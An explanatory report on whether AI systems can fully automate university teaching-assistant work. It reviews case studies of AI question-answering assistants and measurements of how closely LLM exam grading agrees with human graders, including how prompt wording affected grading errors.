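# Can AI Fully Automate University Teaching-Assistant Work?

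## What teaching assistants do, and what counts as automating it

A teaching assistant (TA) is a graduate or advanced undergraduate student whom a university employs to help teach a course under an instructor. TAs answer students' questions, mark and comment on their work, run laboratory and discussion classes, and hold office hours. An AI TA is a software system that does one or more of these tasks. Whether such systems could take over the whole job depends on which tasks it includes, how well people do them now, and how much human checking a course can keep and still count as automated.

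### The role and its tasks

The OECD's *Generative AI as a teaching assistant* (2026), a chapter by University of Pennsylvania researchers in the organisation's report on digital education, traces the role to the late nineteenth century. As enrolments grew and universities began to expect more research from professors, graduate students helped informally by grading papers or supervising laboratories as part of their apprenticeship. When higher education expanded quickly after the Second World War, universities made this a job with defined duties and some training. Time's *The Ubiquitous TA*, published as the baby boom reached American colleges, reported that professors were in short supply and had to spend much of their teaching on older students, so many universities gave TAs a large share of first- and second-year teaching. Graduate students did close to half of the teaching at Harvard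 in 1974, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Graduate Students Caught in the Crunch*.

The job currently has six main parts. Course logistics covers reminders, deadlines and tracking who has handed in what. TAs also answer questions on the course's online forum, by email and after class. Grading means deciding how many marks a piece of work earns, while feedback means telling the student what went wrong and what to do about it. A TA can do either without the other. In sections (small discussion classes attached to a lecture course) and in labs, the TA leads a group, demonstrates techniques and tries to get students talking. Office hours are set times when students can discuss a problem set, a grade or falling behind.

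TAs mostly handle logistics, questions, grading and feedback in writing, which suits current AI well. Sections, labs and many office hours happen face to face, and labs also involve equipment and hands-on work by students. The OECD chapter calls administrative work "easy and fairly non-controversial to replace", and few people would object to automating deadline reminders. People disagree about the other five parts of the job.

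Universities also use the teaching-assistant post to fund graduate study and train future academics. The American Historical Association observed in 1997 that graduate students generally saw the post as financial support first and teaching practice second. Yale's *Teaching Fellowships* rules for doctoral students in public health require two terms of teaching for the degree. Automating every task would therefore not fully replace the post, because the university would still need another way to fund and train graduate students.

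### Human TAs as the standard of comparison

An AI TA competes with the TAs universities actually employ, many of whom are beginners. *Training GTAs in Feedback and Grading Practices* (2026), a paper about a mechanical engineering lab course, reports that engineering departments usually brief new TAs on expectations, class policies and content, but often give them no formal training in how to teach or assess. In lab courses, this often leads to inconsistent grading. Dolan (2026) writes in *Train TFs, Not LLMs*, a student newspaper column, that Harvard's required training lasts two hours. She calls teaching staff "undertrained and overworked", but this is a complaint made while arguing for better training, not a measurement. It still carries some weight because she opposes AI in education yet concedes that her classmates turn to chatbots for lack of human support.

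Inexperience affects what TAs mark. *Training Teaching Assistants*, a guide from a university programme in which graduate students grade the lab reports, explains that most new TAs have never graded before and doubt their ability to judge people close to their own age. They compensate by correcting what they can be sure of, such as formatting, mechanical errors and the punctuation of citations. The OECD chapter cites earlier research with similar findings, in which TAs checked simple correctness and gave little feedback that would help students understand the subject better. It adds that TAs know less about the subject than full academic staff, which limits them on harder questions.

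Training does help TAs grade. *An Evaluation of Grading and Instructional Feedback Skills of Graduate Teaching Assistants* compared TAs' marks on 480 introductory psychology papers with professional graders' marks on the same papers. Between the first and second assignments, the TAs became more accurate and consistent, though unevenly, and their comments improved on seven measures of effectiveness. After the training, they also gave higher grades than the professionals did. Whether an AI grader is "as good as a human TA" therefore depends partly on the TA's training, since it might grade better than an untrained TA but worse than the same TA later in the term.

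Graduate TAs also have limited time for the job, which they fit around their own coursework, research and examinations. *Graduate Teaching Assistants (GTAs)* (2025), a survey of 74 graduate TAs, found that they typically worked 11 to 20 hours a week as TAs, that 30% worked more than 20, and that they wanted more training. The survey is small, but these hours help explain why TAs who grade many lab reports in an evening write less helpful comments on the later ones.

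A fair comparison must also count the advantages of human TAs. Students tend to find TAs more relatable and understanding than professors, and according to the OECD chapter, this closeness eases anxiety and gives students a sense of community. Software that graded as accurately as a tired second-year doctoral student would meet the standard for grading, but it would still have to match the support that student can offer a worried undergraduate in person.

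### How an AI TA works, in outline

Most current AI TAs run on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that has learned from vast amounts of text to answer written instructions. The text given to the model, called the prompt, usually includes more than the student's question. It may also contain the instructor's directions (for example, to give a hint but not the solution), passages from the course materials and, for grading, the student's work and the rubric, which lists what earns or loses marks. The model writes its reply a few characters or a word at a time. It can give different replies to the same prompt, and a wrong reply can be as fluent as a right one.

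Earlier tutoring and question-answering programs could also be sophisticated, but developers had to write much of their content by hand for each subject, at great expense. LLMs have removed most of that cost. An instructor can now set up an AI TA with a syllabus, some lecture notes and a page of directions, so replacing TAs has become a practical question.

How much an error matters depends on the kind of assessment. Formative assessment, such as comments on a draft or a practice quiz, aims to help a student improve, while summative assessment counts towards a grade. According to the OECD chapter, AI can be used safely for formative work because the stakes are lower, while summative work requires greater reliability and fairness. The distinction is sound, but "safely" is too strong. Students who lose marks unfairly have a reason to complain and usually do, but a student who gets a plausible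 but mistaken explanation on a practice quiz may learn the mistake.

### Four levels of automation

A statistics student working out the sample variance of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 posts a message late on a Sunday: "I get 8 but the answer sheet has 10. What did I do wrong?" The squared distances from the mean add up to 40. The student divided by 5, the number of values, but should have divided by 4, one less, because this is a sample. An AI TA could handle the message at any of four levels, which differ in what a person still does.

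1. Drafting. The software suggests a reply that only the TA sees. On Monday morning the TA reads the question, borrows a sentence about the divisor, adds a pointer to last week's lecture and writes the answer. Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) put this arrangement to a randomised trial with 354 students in an introductory economics course, where their system offered suggestions to TAs who were writing feedback on essays.
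2. Approval. The software writes a finished reply and places it in a queue. The TA approves it, corrects it or throws it out, and nothing reaches the student until that happens.
3. Escalation. The software replies on Sunday night within seconds, and nobody reads the reply first. It passes a message to a TA only when it meets something it cannot settle, say because the student insists that the textbook contradicts the answer sheet, or mentions a death in the family and asks for more time.
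4. Full automation. The software answers the question, deals with the follow-up and grants or refuses the extension under rules that the instructor wrote in advance. The course employs no TA. The instructor still sets the problems, decides the policies and runs the course.

Moving from drafting to approval saves the TA some typing, but it also lets the TA send a reply without working out what the student did, which writing the reply would require. The step from approval to escalation is larger, because a student can now act on an error before any person has seen it. Escalation also relies on the software detecting when it can't handle a question. If the AI TA confidently told the student that the answer sheet was wrong, it would not escalate the question, and the TA would never hear about the exchange.

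TA work can be fully automated even if the instructor still hears from some students, because human TAs also pass difficult cases up. But if the instructor has to handle many matters that TAs used to settle, the university has moved that work to someone more expensive instead of automating it.

A single course can use several levels of automation at once, with reminders fully automated, forum questions on escalation and exam grades on approval. The OECD chapter, which uses an AI TA called JeepyTA as its main example, favours such mixtures and argues against replacing human TAs. It proposes that software give the instant, round-the-clock help that people cannot, and pass them the cases that need judgement. This is mostly an argument about what universities should want. Whether they could automate more is a separate question that needs its own criteria.

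### Three tests for full automation

The first requirement is coverage, which means the software has to do every routine task, not only the ones that are easy to do in text. Suppose a course employs ten TAs and an AI TA takes over 80% of their hours. The course may then need only two TAs, which is a drastic change for the other eight but not full automation. If the remaining hours are all in the lab, better grading software will not replace the last two TAs.

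Quality also has to match that of human TAs in the worst cases as well as on average. One grader might be off by 2 points on each of 200 exams marked out of 100, while another marks 196 of them exactly right and gives zero to four perfect papers, perhaps because the pages were scanned sideways. Both have an average error of 2 points, but no department would consider them equally good. Human TAs also make gross errors, so the software doesn't have to be perfect. But its worst errors should be no more frequent, severe or hard to catch than theirs, and should not fall more heavily on some students than on others.

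The last test is that someone answers for errors. When a TA misgrades an exam, the student can ask the TA to explain, the instructor can overrule the mark, and the department can decline to hire that TA again. An AI TA can generate an explanation but cannot bear the consequences of its mistakes. Full automation therefore needs a named person, most naturally the instructor of record (the person officially responsible for the course and its grades), with the authority and time to correct errors. Finding the time is harder, because the usual reason for automating is to save staff time.

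A system could pass any one of these tests and fail the others. Excellent grading software fails the responsibility test if students cannot appeal their grades, and a patient chatbot fails the coverage test if it cannot supervise a titration.

### How capable AI is now

AI's general ability to do paid work has risen very fast. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, on 240 freelance projects, most of them from online job platforms. The agents received each client's brief and input files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least equal to the work a professional had delivered. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score had reached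 15.8% by the following summer. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a score of 41.3% for its newest model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

These numbers are only a rough guide to TA work, and they are misleading in both directions. Mazeika and colleagues left out teamwork, physical labour and projects that require interaction with the client, giving tutoring as an example, so the index has no counterpart to office hours or labs. But it includes many animation, architecture and 3D design projects, which the early agents did badly, while report writing was already among their successes. A TA's written tasks may well be easier for AI than the typical project in the index. They are certainly shorter, since the median project took a professional 11.5 hours and the question about the variance takes a TA a few minutes.

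The index also counts successes without measuring how much harm the failures do. A client can see that a logo is bad and refuse to pay, but a first-year student often cannot tell a bad explanation from a good one. A second AI system cannot always be trusted to tell them apart either. When the Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge in place of its human evaluators, the judge ranked the AI models in roughly the right order but scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, compared with the human evaluators' 6.25%. Part of the problem was that judging a 3D model requires operating specialist software, which grading essays does not.

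Tests on ordinary office work have given similar results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. However, the evidence on training shows that universities often expect less of a new TA.

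## Answering students' questions

Answering students' written questions was an early goal for AI TAs and remains a popular one. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), 84% of the instructors wanted AI to give students help on demand, including with the syllabus and with concepts. A syllabus question such as "Is there a word limit?" has one short answer, which the instructor has already decided, so a system only has to find it. A concept question needs an explanation, and a good explanation depends on what the student already understands.

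### Jill Watson

In January 2016, Georgia Tech introduced an AI TA called Jill Watson in an online master's course on artificial intelligence. According to Georgia Tech's *Artificial Intelligence Course Creates AI Teaching Assistant* (2016), the course's 300 or so students posted roughly 10,000 messages a term, far more than Professor Ashok Goel and eight human TAs could handle. But students asked the same questions every term, such as how long an assignment should be, which software libraries they could use and how much they could work together, so the forum's archive of about 40,000 postings already held many of the answers.

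Goel and Polepeddi (2018) explain in *Jill Watson* that the system used this archive of past questions and TAs' answers, sorted into categories. When a new question arrived, the software estimated its category, looked up a stored answer and returned it only if its confidence in the category was above 97%. This threshold does not mean that 97% of the answers were right. Early on, keywords easily misled the software. When one student asked about organising a meet-up to go over the video lessons, it recommended a textbook to supplement the video lessons. Staff checked each answer before posting it until March, when they let the software post by itself.

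Jill Watson left most questions to the human TAs. The first version answered only a small percentage, but those answers were almost always right or nearly right. A rebuilt version in spring 2017 answered 34% of the questions about the course's three assignments, and 91% of those answers were correct. Out of every 100 such questions, it answered about 31 correctly and 3 incorrectly, and left 66 to the human TAs. Goel and Polepeddi thought it was too early to say whether this had reduced the staff's workload.

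### From stored answers to generated ones

The original Jill Watson could only reuse answers that a TA had already given. An LLM can answer new questions and follow-ups, which removes most of that limit. *The Future of Teaching Assistants* (2025), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity, says that Goel still needed human TAs for questions about course content in 2016, but that AI can now answer those "pretty well for nearly every undergraduate course". This is an experienced observer's impression, and the measured results are more mixed.

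A later version of Jill Watson runs on ChatGPT. In *The Return of Jill Watson*, Goel describes how the software finds relevant passages in the syllabus, textbook or lecture transcripts and passes them to the model. It declines to answer if the passages don't contain enough information, and it checks that the reply agrees with them before the student sees it. In tests before the autumn 2023 term, it correctly answered about 75% to 80% of questions based on sources such as syllabi, and typically more than 90% of those based on textbooks. A person would find the syllabus questions easier. The model probably does better on textbook questions because it learned much of the subject in training, whereas a due date may appear in only one line of one document. If the search misses that line, the model has no other source for the answer.

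### Building an answer step by step

In *A Large-Scale Real-World Evaluation of an LLM-Based Virtual Teaching Assistant*, Kweon, Nam and colleagues (2025) describe in unusual detail how such a system works. They built an AI TA for an introductory AI programming course for graduate students at KAIST, a South Korean university, and ran it for 14 weeks in autumn 2024. It used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model of that year, with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant passages in the course materials and gives them to the model along with the question. Retrieval is necessary because the model's training did not include the term's project instructions, and sending every document with every question would be slow and expensive.

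To prepare for students' questions, the team collected 59 course materials over the term, consisting of lecture slides, code notebooks and class recordings transcribed by speech-recognition software. A program split the long documents into chunks of 2,048 tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, so a chunk holds roughly 1,500 English words. Neighbouring chunks share 256 tokens, so a sentence that falls on a cut usually still appears whole in one of them. The program also put the lecture's date and title at the top of each chunk. The team added new chunks after each class and had 1,502 by the end of term.

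Another model then turned each chunk into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents what the text is about. Texts with related meanings get similar lists even if they have few words in common, which helps to avoid the kind of keyword mistake that Jill Watson made over the meet-up. A common way to compare two embeddings, *a* and *b*, is cosine similarity:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

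The top line multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom line corrects for their size. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but this example uses two. Suppose a question has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), a project description has (0.6, 0.8) and a lecture on another topic has (0, 1). All three have size 1, so only the top line matters. The question scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 against the project description and 0 + 0.6 = 0.6 against the lecture, so the software picks the project description.

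Follow-up questions need an extra step. In an example from Kweon and colleagues, a student asks "When is Project 1 due?" and then "What is the task about?" The course had three projects and many practice exercises. The second question doesn't name any of them, so its embedding would be about equally close to all their descriptions. The system therefore gives the whole conversation to gpt-4o-mini, which writes a self-contained search query, "Project 1 task contents". The software embeds this query and retrieves the five closest stored chunks. The team chose five after trying other numbers, because more chunks can improve accuracy but make each answer slower and more expensive.

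Finally, gpt-4o-mini receives the conversation, the latest question, the five chunks and a set of standing instructions, and writes the explanation of Project 1. The instructions include the course schedule and today's date, which the model needs to work out what a student means by "last week's practice".

A mistake at any of these steps can spoil the answer. If the student has moved on to Project 2 but the search query still names Project 1, the search will find the wrong description and the model will summarise it clearly and accurately. In *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education*, Shapiro and Lindemann (2026) trace poor answers to four causes: the system loses track of the conversation, the passage is missing, a filter rejects a useful passage, or the model misstates a correctly retrieved passage. A larger model fixes only some of these. They built CourseChat, an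 AI tutor for six business courses at the University of Lethbridge in Canada, which shows students the passages behind each answer. They warn that the model can cite a real passage and still misread it, so citations help students check an answer but don't guarantee that it is right.

### Use, cost and trust at KAIST

In the KAIST course, 472 of the 477 students agreed to take part in the study. They had 3,869 exchanges with the AI TA. Running the models and storing the conversations cost about $180, or roughly 5 cents per exchange, while a human TA paid $20 an hour costs a dollar every three minutes. But the $180 doesn't include the work of building the system, and all eight human TAs stayed on to run coding sessions and help with projects. People also handled critical questions and anything about grades, either in live sessions or on the course website.

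Half of the students never used the AI TA, while six students accounted for 30% of the exchanges. Students with no coding experience used it most, averaging 62 exchanges, while advanced programmers averaged fewer than 5. The AI TA received about 27 times as many questions as the 144 that students had asked staff on the course's online platform the year before. Questions about machine-learning theory rose from 8% to 35% of the total. One reason may be embarrassment, since 58% of the students said they had at some point held back a question from a human instructor because they felt uncomfortable, didn't want to be a burden or feared it would sound silly.

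The AI TA therefore seems to have answered mostly questions that the TAs would never have received. That is good for students, but it means that the TAs were not saved the work of answering all 3,869 questions. In some courses, students use AI TAs very little. In OpenAI's *How AI Teaching Assistants Are Transforming Online Graduate Programs*, an instructor at the University of San Diego says that the AI TAs on two online master's programmes answered about 200 questions in eight months. OpenAI sells the underlying technology, so it had little reason to choose a figure that made usage look low.

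KAIST's students trusted the AI TA less than people. At the end of the course, they rated their trust in its answers at 3.51 out of 5, up from the 3.27 they had expected before trying it but below the 4.38 they gave human instructors. They rated its helpfulness at 3.54, against 3.96 for people. When the researchers asked frequent users about problems, 69 reported none and 10 reported wrong or invented answers. These figures cover only the errors that students noticed, because Kweon and colleagues did not mark the answers themselves. In *Test-Driven, AI-Assisted Learning* (2026), a survey of one small class, 7 of 18 students said they could rarely or only sometimes tell when an AI explanation was wrong.

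### Who sees the answer first

JeepyTA, the University of Pennsylvania system, lets instructors choose whether its forum replies appear immediately or wait for approval. They can choose differently for each type of question, for instance by checking only the replies about course logistics. Separate AI models can also decide whether to hold each reply. If the course materials lack a detail, JeepyTA refers the student to a TA or the instructor instead of guessing.

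The OECD chapter's account of JeepyTA comes from the team that built it. In autumn 2023, JeepyTA tried to answer 89 posts, and staff approved 22 of the replies. It wrote each one in about 40 seconds, and staff approved them after 38 minutes on average. The median wait for any answer fell to 2.23 hours, from 7.09 hours in the same course a year earlier. Answers written entirely by people also came faster, after 4.14 hours. The chapter attributes this to JeepyTA freeing up staff time, but 22 replies is not much work over a whole term, and the two terms may have differed in other ways. People still had to deal with most of the posts. Staff may have rejected some of JeepyTA's replies as wrong and answered other posts before they got to its reply, so the approval rate doesn't measure how often JeepyTA was right.

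EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, put the steps in the opposite order for its first calculus course: students saw the AI's answer first and the instructor checked it afterwards. The course needed help because students had once posted nearly 700 questions in three weeks of exam preparation. Barghorn, Sotnikova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Mathematics Education*, took a small, openly available model, a version of DeepSeek R1, and fine-tuned it, meaning that they trained it further on examples from the course. The examples were 2,588 past student questions with answers that the instructor had written or checked. Five calculus instructors then rated the model's answers to 150 other questions, with the following results:

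| What the instructors judged | Share of the 150 answers |
|---|---|
| Fully correct | 75.3% |
| Mostly correct, with minor issues | 12% |
| Complete | 64% |
| Gave exactly the kind of help the student wanted | 44.7% |
| As good as the instructor's answer, or better | 36% |

The comparison in the last row is demanding because the course instructor has taught for more than 20 years. A new TA might not have matched the instructor's answers much more often than the model did. The fourth row shows a weakness that a test of correctness would miss. The model explained things well but was much worse at giving a hint, checking a student's result or clearing up a small confusion. It tended to write a long explanation whatever the student wanted.

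This mattered more once the system went live in autumn 2025. By late November students had asked 569 questions. The instructor, who aimed to review every answer within 24 hours, left 26.3% as they were, added a comment to 27.6%, edited 1.4% and deleted 44.7%. Most of the deleted answers were mathematically correct but either were too complicated or answered a different question from the one the student had in mind. Yet 81% of the 105 users who answered a survey said the system's replies matched their questions well or perfectly. Perhaps the instructor was too strict, but students may also be poor judges of whether an explanation suits them. Since a bad answer could stay up for a day, some students will have read one and never learned that the instructor had removed it.

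A newer model would probably make fewer mathematical mistakes. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) tested models released between May 2024 and February 2026 on assignment questions. The models solved nearly all the Python problems, and the newer ones did clearly better on the harder game theory problems. But the EPFL instructor complained mostly about the AI failing to recognise when a student wanted only a hint, which is a different skill from solving exercises.

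Universities also don't always use the best model available. EPFL's model was about 56 times cheaper to run than GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Lethbridge keeps textbooks and students' conversations on campus by running a small model on its own computers, where several larger models were too slow. The error rates from Georgia Tech and EPFL therefore come from old or deliberately small models. The best AI of late 2026 would probably be wrong less often, but a university on a tight budget may get similar error rates.

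### How answers go wrong

Some errors occur because a course fact is missing or outdated. Suppose an instructor announces in class that a deadline has moved from Monday to the Friday before, and nobody updates the syllabus. The AI TA retrieves the syllabus, cites it, and gives Monday as the deadline, so the student hands the work in three days late. JeepyTA's developers have tried to prevent this by having the system retain instructors' later announcements. If the materials don't contain the fact at all, the result depends on the system's instructions. KAIST's instructions allowed the model to answer without the retrieved passages when it didn't need them, which is useful for a general programming question but risky for one about course rules. *BLADE* (2026), about an assistant for a language-processing course, describes a stricter approach in which the model may use only the material it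 receives and must indicate when that material is insufficient. Strictness also has a drawback, since even with KAIST's looser instructions, some students found the answers too tied to the course materials.

Advice can also be sound in general but wrong for the course. The OECD chapter gives an example from a course on educational data, where students build models that predict how learners will do. A general chatbot may suggest randomly splitting the data into one part for building the model and another for testing it. If the data contain 50 records for each learner, most learners will appear in both parts, and the test won't show how well the model works for new learners. The course therefore requires students to keep all of a learner's records in the same part. A student who followed the chatbot's advice would see nothing wrong, since the code would run and might even produce a better score,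 and the mistake would be found only when someone graded the work.

It is even harder to detect when an AI gives a solution instead of a hint. One EPFL student was stuck on an infinite series because of the changing powers of 2 in the denominator, and asked only for a hint. A full solution would be correct, and the student might well be grateful for it, but it would do the part of the exercise that the student was meant to do. Developers usually try to prevent this with instructions. BLADE's instructions forbid homework answers and code solutions, and San Diego's AI TAs refuse to give quiz answers and offer study tips instead. A single way of answering was not enough at EPFL, so during the term the team added a step that sorts questions by type and gives the model different instructions for each.

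Sometimes the AI TA cannot see what the student is working on. JeepyTA had limited success in finding some programming errors, possibly because it had no access to the students' datasets. Correct code may still fail if, for example, somebody has typed "none" in a column of numbers. A human TA would open the file and see the problem. Without the file, an AI TA can only list likely causes or confidently suggest a change that makes no difference. When it has the right material, it can be better than a person at spotting small slips. JeepyTA once noticed that a student had typed \ instead of |. Better access to students' work should solve much of this problem, though the model may also need to read images, since many EPFL students sent photos of their handwritten notes.

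### Being right once and being right every time

An instructor might test an AI TA by asking it fifty likely questions and reading the answers. Fifty correct answers would be encouraging, but they wouldn't show that the next student to ask one of those questions would get the same answer. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how large the gap can be between answering a question correctly once and doing so reliably. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four close variants, and 18 recent models answered each question six times.

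The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. The researchers then calculated how often a model would get all four variants in a group right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row. By that standard, the same five models averaged 86%. Even a small weakness lowers this score sharply. A model that answers a question correctly on five of six tries scores 83% for a single try but 33% for being right four times running, because only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four of those six tries avoid the wrong one.

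If errors were scattered at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The best models did better than that because their errors clustered on particular questions. Often a model had trouble with just one of the four variants and always got the other three right. In a course, two students could ask the same thing in slightly different words and only one might get a correct answer. Testing each question only once would probably miss this problem.

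These percentages are not error rates for an AI TA, because the researchers chose questions that some models had already got wrong, and the models had no course materials or other tools. Images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The nine best models scored 83% to 97% for consistency on groups of text-only questions, and 64% to 89% on groups with images. An AI TA is probably much more reliable on a typed question about a deadline than on a photo of a circuit or a graph.

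Unreliable answers would matter less if the software could identify them and pass those questions to a person. The wording of an answer is a poor guide to its reliability. Kelly and colleagues used another AI model to look for expressions of doubt in wrong answers. It found them in 39% of the cases it examined from Anthropic's models, 14% from Google's and 7% from OpenAI's. A system that escalated only when an answer expressed doubt would therefore miss most of the mistakes. The first Jill Watson used a separate confidence score for this purpose. Its ChatGPT-based successor compares each answer with the course materials, which can catch a reply that contradicts the syllabus but can't detect that the syllabus itself is out of date.

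People are not perfectly reliable either. On the questions from *Humanity's First Exam* that were also given to human volunteers, each person was right 91% of the time, which is below the single-try score of the best models. *Trajectories Through Parsons Problems* (2026) describes a programming-help system by Phung and colleagues in which students could ask an instructor if an AI hint didn't help. The instructors' feedback was wrong or insufficient about half the time, even when they knew the subject well. The AI had already failed in these cases, so instructors would presumably do better on ordinary questions. But if an AI TA takes over the ordinary questions, human TAs will mostly get the difficult ones, and many of those TAs are beginners.

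## Grading assignments and exams

KAIST's AI TA answered thousands of questions, but people still handled everything related to grades. Automating grading is appealing because a single long exam in a large course can take people hundreds of hours to mark. Grading is also easier to test than most TA work, since researchers can have a model and human graders mark the same exams and compare the results.

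### How a model grades an exam

The instructor first writes a rubric and usually a reference solution to compare with the student's answer. For each question, software sends an AI model a separate prompt containing the question, the rubric, the student's answer, and any reference solution or general guidelines. The model returns a score with reasons, and the software adds up the scores. In a trial, researchers compare the results with marks that people gave independently.

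Grading one question per call keeps each prompt short, but the model can't check whether a mistake in part (b) follows from one in part (a) unless the software also includes the earlier part. Leaving out the reference solution can also change the marks. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026), one small Google model marked a 35-point exam 1.8 points too low with the solution and 3.3 points too high without it. Ordinary software should add up the marks. *Beyond Grading Accuracy* (2026), a study of exam diagrams, reports that an earlier system had the model calculate the total, which was often wrong.

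### Measuring agreement

Suppose a person and a model grade the same four exams:

| Student | Human mark | Machine mark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 29 | +1 |
| B | 20 | 18 | −2 |
| C | 31 | 31 | 0 |
| D | 12 | 16 | +4 |

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the gap, ignoring its direction. If *h* is the human mark, *m* the machine mark and *n* the number of exams, then

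MAE = (1/*n*) × Σ |*m* − *h*| = (1 + 2 + 0 + 4) / 4 = 1.75

The signed error keeps the direction and shows whether the machine is generous or harsh overall:

signed error = (1/*n*) × Σ (*m* − *h*) = (1 − 2 + 0 + 4) / 4 = +0.75

The machine's grades differ from the human grader's by 1.75 points on average and tend to be slightly higher. Small average differences can still hide a changed result for an individual student. If the pass mark is 14, student D fails with the human grader but passes with the machine.

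Many studies also report weighted kappa, which compares the actual disagreement with the disagreement that chance would produce:

κ = 1 − (Σ *w* × *O*) / (Σ *w* × *E*)

The sums run over every possible pair of marks, *u* from the human and *v* from the machine. *O* is the share of students who received that pair, and *E* is the share who would receive it if someone shuffled the machine's marks among the students. In the most common version, the weight *w* is (*u* − *v*)² / (*L* − 1)², where *L* is the number of possible marks, so a four-point gap counts 16 times as much as a one-point gap. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement.

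In the example, the squared gap between human and machine marks averages 5.25 for the real pairs and 98.5 over all 16 possible pairs. The (*L* − 1)² cancels, so kappa is 1 − 5.25 / 98.5, or 0.95. That would be an excellent result in a published study, even though one of the four students passed instead of failing.

Correlation is easier to misread because it only measures whether two sets of marks rise and fall together. If one grader gave every student five points fewer than another did, their marks would still correlate perfectly.

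### Two exams that people graded twice

The most thorough recent test comes from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia, which is unrelated to South Korea's KAIST. In September 2026, Habibullah and colleagues published results for two exams from different courses. The first was a practical computer vision exam taken by 570 students, with three programming questions worth 35 points in total. The second was a machine learning exam taken by 1,038 students and worth about 65 points. Two people had independently graded every submission.

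On the first exam, the two human graders' totals differed by 2.61 points on average. This gap is the benchmark for a machine, since nobody knows the "true" mark. Among the ten pairs of graders who shared the work, the average difference ranged from 0.85 to 3.55 points, so a student's result depended partly on who graded it.

The researchers tried 171 combinations of model and instructions on this exam. The best, Google's Gemini 3 Flash with a neutral instruction, had a mean absolute error (MAE) of 1.64 against the average of the two human marks. With the same instruction, the MAE was 1.86 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2.43 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 3.54 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. On the second exam, where the gap between human markers was 5.13, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 had MAEs of 3.40, 3.54 and 4.37, respectively.

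Comparing 1.64 with 2.61 favours the machine because averaging two people's marks cancels some of their individual quirks, making the average an easier target than either person's marks. If a third, equally good human grader marked the same work, and all three made independent errors that followed the same bell curve, the third person's MAE against the average of the other two would be about 13% below the human-human gap of 2.61, or roughly 2.26. GPT-5.5's 2.43 is therefore below the gap but no better than one would expect of another person.

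The researchers corrected for this with a paired third-grader test. For each student, with human marks *g*₁ and *g*₂ and machine mark *m*, they calculated

*d* = ½ (|*m* − *g*₁| + |*m* − *g*₂|) − |*g*₁ − *g*₂|

If the two human graders gave 24 and 28 and the machine gave 27, *d* is ½ (3 + 1) − 4 = −2, so the machine was closer to the humans than they were to each other. If both humans gave 25 and the machine gave 27, *d* is +2. For a third human grader of the same quality, *d* would average about zero over many students.

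Gemini 3 Flash (−0.54 on average) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (−0.37) were both clearly better than another human grader. GPT-5.5 (+0.19) was statistically indistinguishable from another human grader, and Claude Opus 5 (+1.13) was worse. These are strong results, especially since the models saw only the students' code and text. The software did not run the code or give the models any plots or results the students' code had produced.

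"Better" here means more consistent with the human graders, which doesn't always mean more correct. If both graders missed a bug, a model that found it and took off a point would be rated worse than one that also missed it.

### How one instruction ruined the grading

The neutral instruction told the model that it was "a strict but fair teaching assistant". The researchers also tried a harsher one. It called the model a harsh TA, told it to award the lowest defensible score for incomplete or faulty work, and added: "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." An instructor worried about generous grading might easily write something similar. This is how it changed the MAE on the 35-point exam for some of the models:

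| Model | Neutral instruction | Harsh instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.43 | 4.43 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.54 | 5.17 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B (open-weight) | 3.14 | 3.78 |
| GLM-4-32B (open-weight) | 2.85 | 9.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (open-weight) | 4.52 | 13.52 |
| Mistral-Small-24B (open-weight) | 3.66 | 26.03 |

Universities can run open-weight models on their own computers because the developers publish the model files. Of the 17 that the researchers tested, 14 ended up with an MAE of 8 or more, over three times the gap between human graders. Mistral-Small-24B and one other model gave almost every student zero, and a third model gave an average of 0.56 points out of 35. An instructor could not have predicted this from the neutral results. GLM-4-32B had been the best open-weight model under the neutral instruction, and larger models were not reliably safer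 than small ones.

Even without the harsh tone, the ban on partial credit was enough to make two of three models stop grading. When the researchers replaced "harsh" with "fair" but kept the two sentences about withholding credit, Mistral-Small-24B still gave almost everyone zero. The models also had no way to check whether a task ran correctly.

The errors may have arisen because the ban contradicted the rubric, which divided each question into small steps with points for each. In one case, both human graders gave a student 12 out of 12 for a question, while the model gave 0 even though its written reasons listed steps worth 10 points. Removing the itemised list of points should have eased the conflict, but the errors grew in all five models tested, and the researchers do not settle on a cause.

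On the machine learning exam, the same harsh instruction made ten of the 17 open-weight models worse and seven better. Fifteen of the 17 had graded this exam too generously under the neutral instruction, so for some the harsh instruction offset that generosity. A lenient instruction also had opposite effects on the two exams for GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model. On the first exam, it had marked 4.45 points too low, and leniency cut its MAE from 4.69 to 2.69. On the second, leniency raised its MAE from 4.30 to 8.30. An instructor who adjusts the wording until it works on last year's exam may therefore make this year's grades worse.

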